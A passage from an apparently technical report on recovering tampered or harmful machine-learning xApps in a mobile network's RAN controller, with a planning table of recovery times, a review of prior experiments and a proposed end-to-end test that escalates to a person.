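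Recovery takes far longer when the operator has no clean server or no sound model. The times below are assumptions for planning:

| Situation | Longest step | Time on the fallback alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean spare server and exact copy | Ten-minute trial | 10 minutes |
| Intrusion, no clean spare server | Four-hour investigation | 4 hours 40 minutes, including half an hour to rebuild the host |
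| Harmful approved model, retraining possible | One day of tests | About a day |
| Harmful approved model, new vendor needed | Two weeks of integration and tests | About two weeks |

The fallback must therefore be designed to handle the busiest hour of the day, not just ten quiet minutes. During a long replacement, it also has to cope with concerts, equipment failures and new cells.

### Tests of the complete sequence

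Researchers have tested several parts of this sequence separately. Alimohammadi et al. detected altered code in a running xApp but only proposed the recovery and reinstallation steps. Parra-Ullauri et al. tested and deployed an xApp without altering or restoring it. Uddin et al. used recorded data instead of a live RIC and left the harmful model in place. Rahaman et al. and Ponader et al. damaged models and restored them automatically, but these were image and language models outside a mobile network.

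None of these experiments performs all four steps: altering a running network model, detecting the change, restoring the model automatically and confirming that service has recovered. The timeline above therefore combines measurements from separate systems with assumptions, and its total could be wrong even if each measurement is right. For example, loading a model might slow down other xApps on the same server.

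An operator could run the complete sequence in a test network by changing the weights of a traffic-steering xApp and recording dropped connections until the restored model has full control. In a second run, the operator should leave the simulated attacker's access open to check that the system stops restoring the model after the permitted number of attempts and calls a person.
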